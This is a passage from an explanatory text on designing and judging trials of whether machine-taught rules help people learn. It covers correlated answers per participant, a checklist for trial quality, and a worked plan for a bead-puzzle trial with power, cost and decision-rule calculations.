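Counting answers instead of people makes a trial seem to have more data than it does. Suppose 30 people in each group answer 20 questions, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Each group gives 600 answers, but the correction for school classes applies, with a person in place of a class. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. If the analysis treats all the answers as independent, an explanation with no effect will appear to have a significant one about 37 per cent of the time.

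The published figures for the sorting trial suggest that Ai and colleagues treated each person's eight answers in this way. The easiest remedy is to use one average score per person. The main alternative is a mixed-effects model, which can allow for some people being better overall than others. *Explanation Navigator* used this method.

### A checklist

Someone planning a trial can use these questions in advance, and a reader can put them to a published one:

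- Who took part, and what did they know beforehand?
- Did the self-learning group have room to improve, and room to get worse?
- Did chance decide who saw the explanation?
- Did both groups see the same examples and right answers for the same length of time?
- Was the material out of sight during the test, and were the cases new?
- Which outcome did the researchers name as the main one before they saw any data?
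- How many people did they leave out, under what rule, and does the result survive putting them back?
- What size of effect could the trial detect, counting people and not answers?
- If the paper claims "no effect", does the confidence interval exclude every effect that would matter?
- Did anyone test the participants again later?

### A worked plan

The earlier bead puzzle, with its twelve strings and its rule about the bead after the first black one, is a convenient example. The trial tests whether the rule helps adults with no training in logic or programming.

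**Groups.** The researcher recruits 400 people, gives them a short reasoning test, and sorts them into blocks by score. People within each block are then randomly assigned to one of two groups, with 200 people in each group overall. Everyone studies the twelve strings and their markings for five minutes. The machine-taught group also sees the rule in one English sentence, which the researcher has checked against the program. The self-learning group instead sees a sentence of similar length about the number and colours of the beads.

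**Outcome.** The strings and sentences disappear, and everyone judges 20 new strings, ten of which are lucky. There is no "don't know" box, so people who are unsure have to guess. The main outcome is each person's percentage of right answers.

**Exclusions.** Before assigning participants to groups, the researcher excludes anyone who can't follow the instructions. After that, the researcher excludes nobody and gives anyone who quits before the test a score of 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

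The researcher decides that a gain of 8 percentage points would make the rule worth teaching. If the pilot gives a standard deviation of 20 points, that gain is 0.4 standard deviations. With 200 people in each group, the trial would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5 per cent significance level. *Explanation Navigator* paid $6.10 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, the first session would cost about $2,440 for all 400 participants, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

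**Decision rule.** The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/200), or 2 points. The tests then give these verdicts:

| Taught group minus self-learning group | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +5.6 points or more | The rule helped |
| Between −4.7 and +4.7 points | No difference that matters |
| −5.6 points or less | The rule did harm |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The first and third verdicts require p < 0.005, and the second requires the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie within 8 points of zero. The cut-offs depend on how widely the scores vary. With a standard deviation of 25 points, they would be 7.0 points for the first and third verdicts and 3.9 for the second, and more results would be inconclusive. Under the original plan, a gain of 6 points would meet Michie's criterion for these people, but its 95 per cent interval, about 2 to 10 points, would be too wide to show whether the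 rule was worth teaching.

A week later, everyone takes a delayed test, judging 20 more strings without seeing the rule or the examples again. The researcher applies the same decision rule to this test, but only if the first test showed a benefit. Because the order of the tests is fixed, the second needs no correction for multiple testing. If a fifth of the people don't return, the remaining 160 per group give about 78 per cent power to detect a lasting gain of 8 points.
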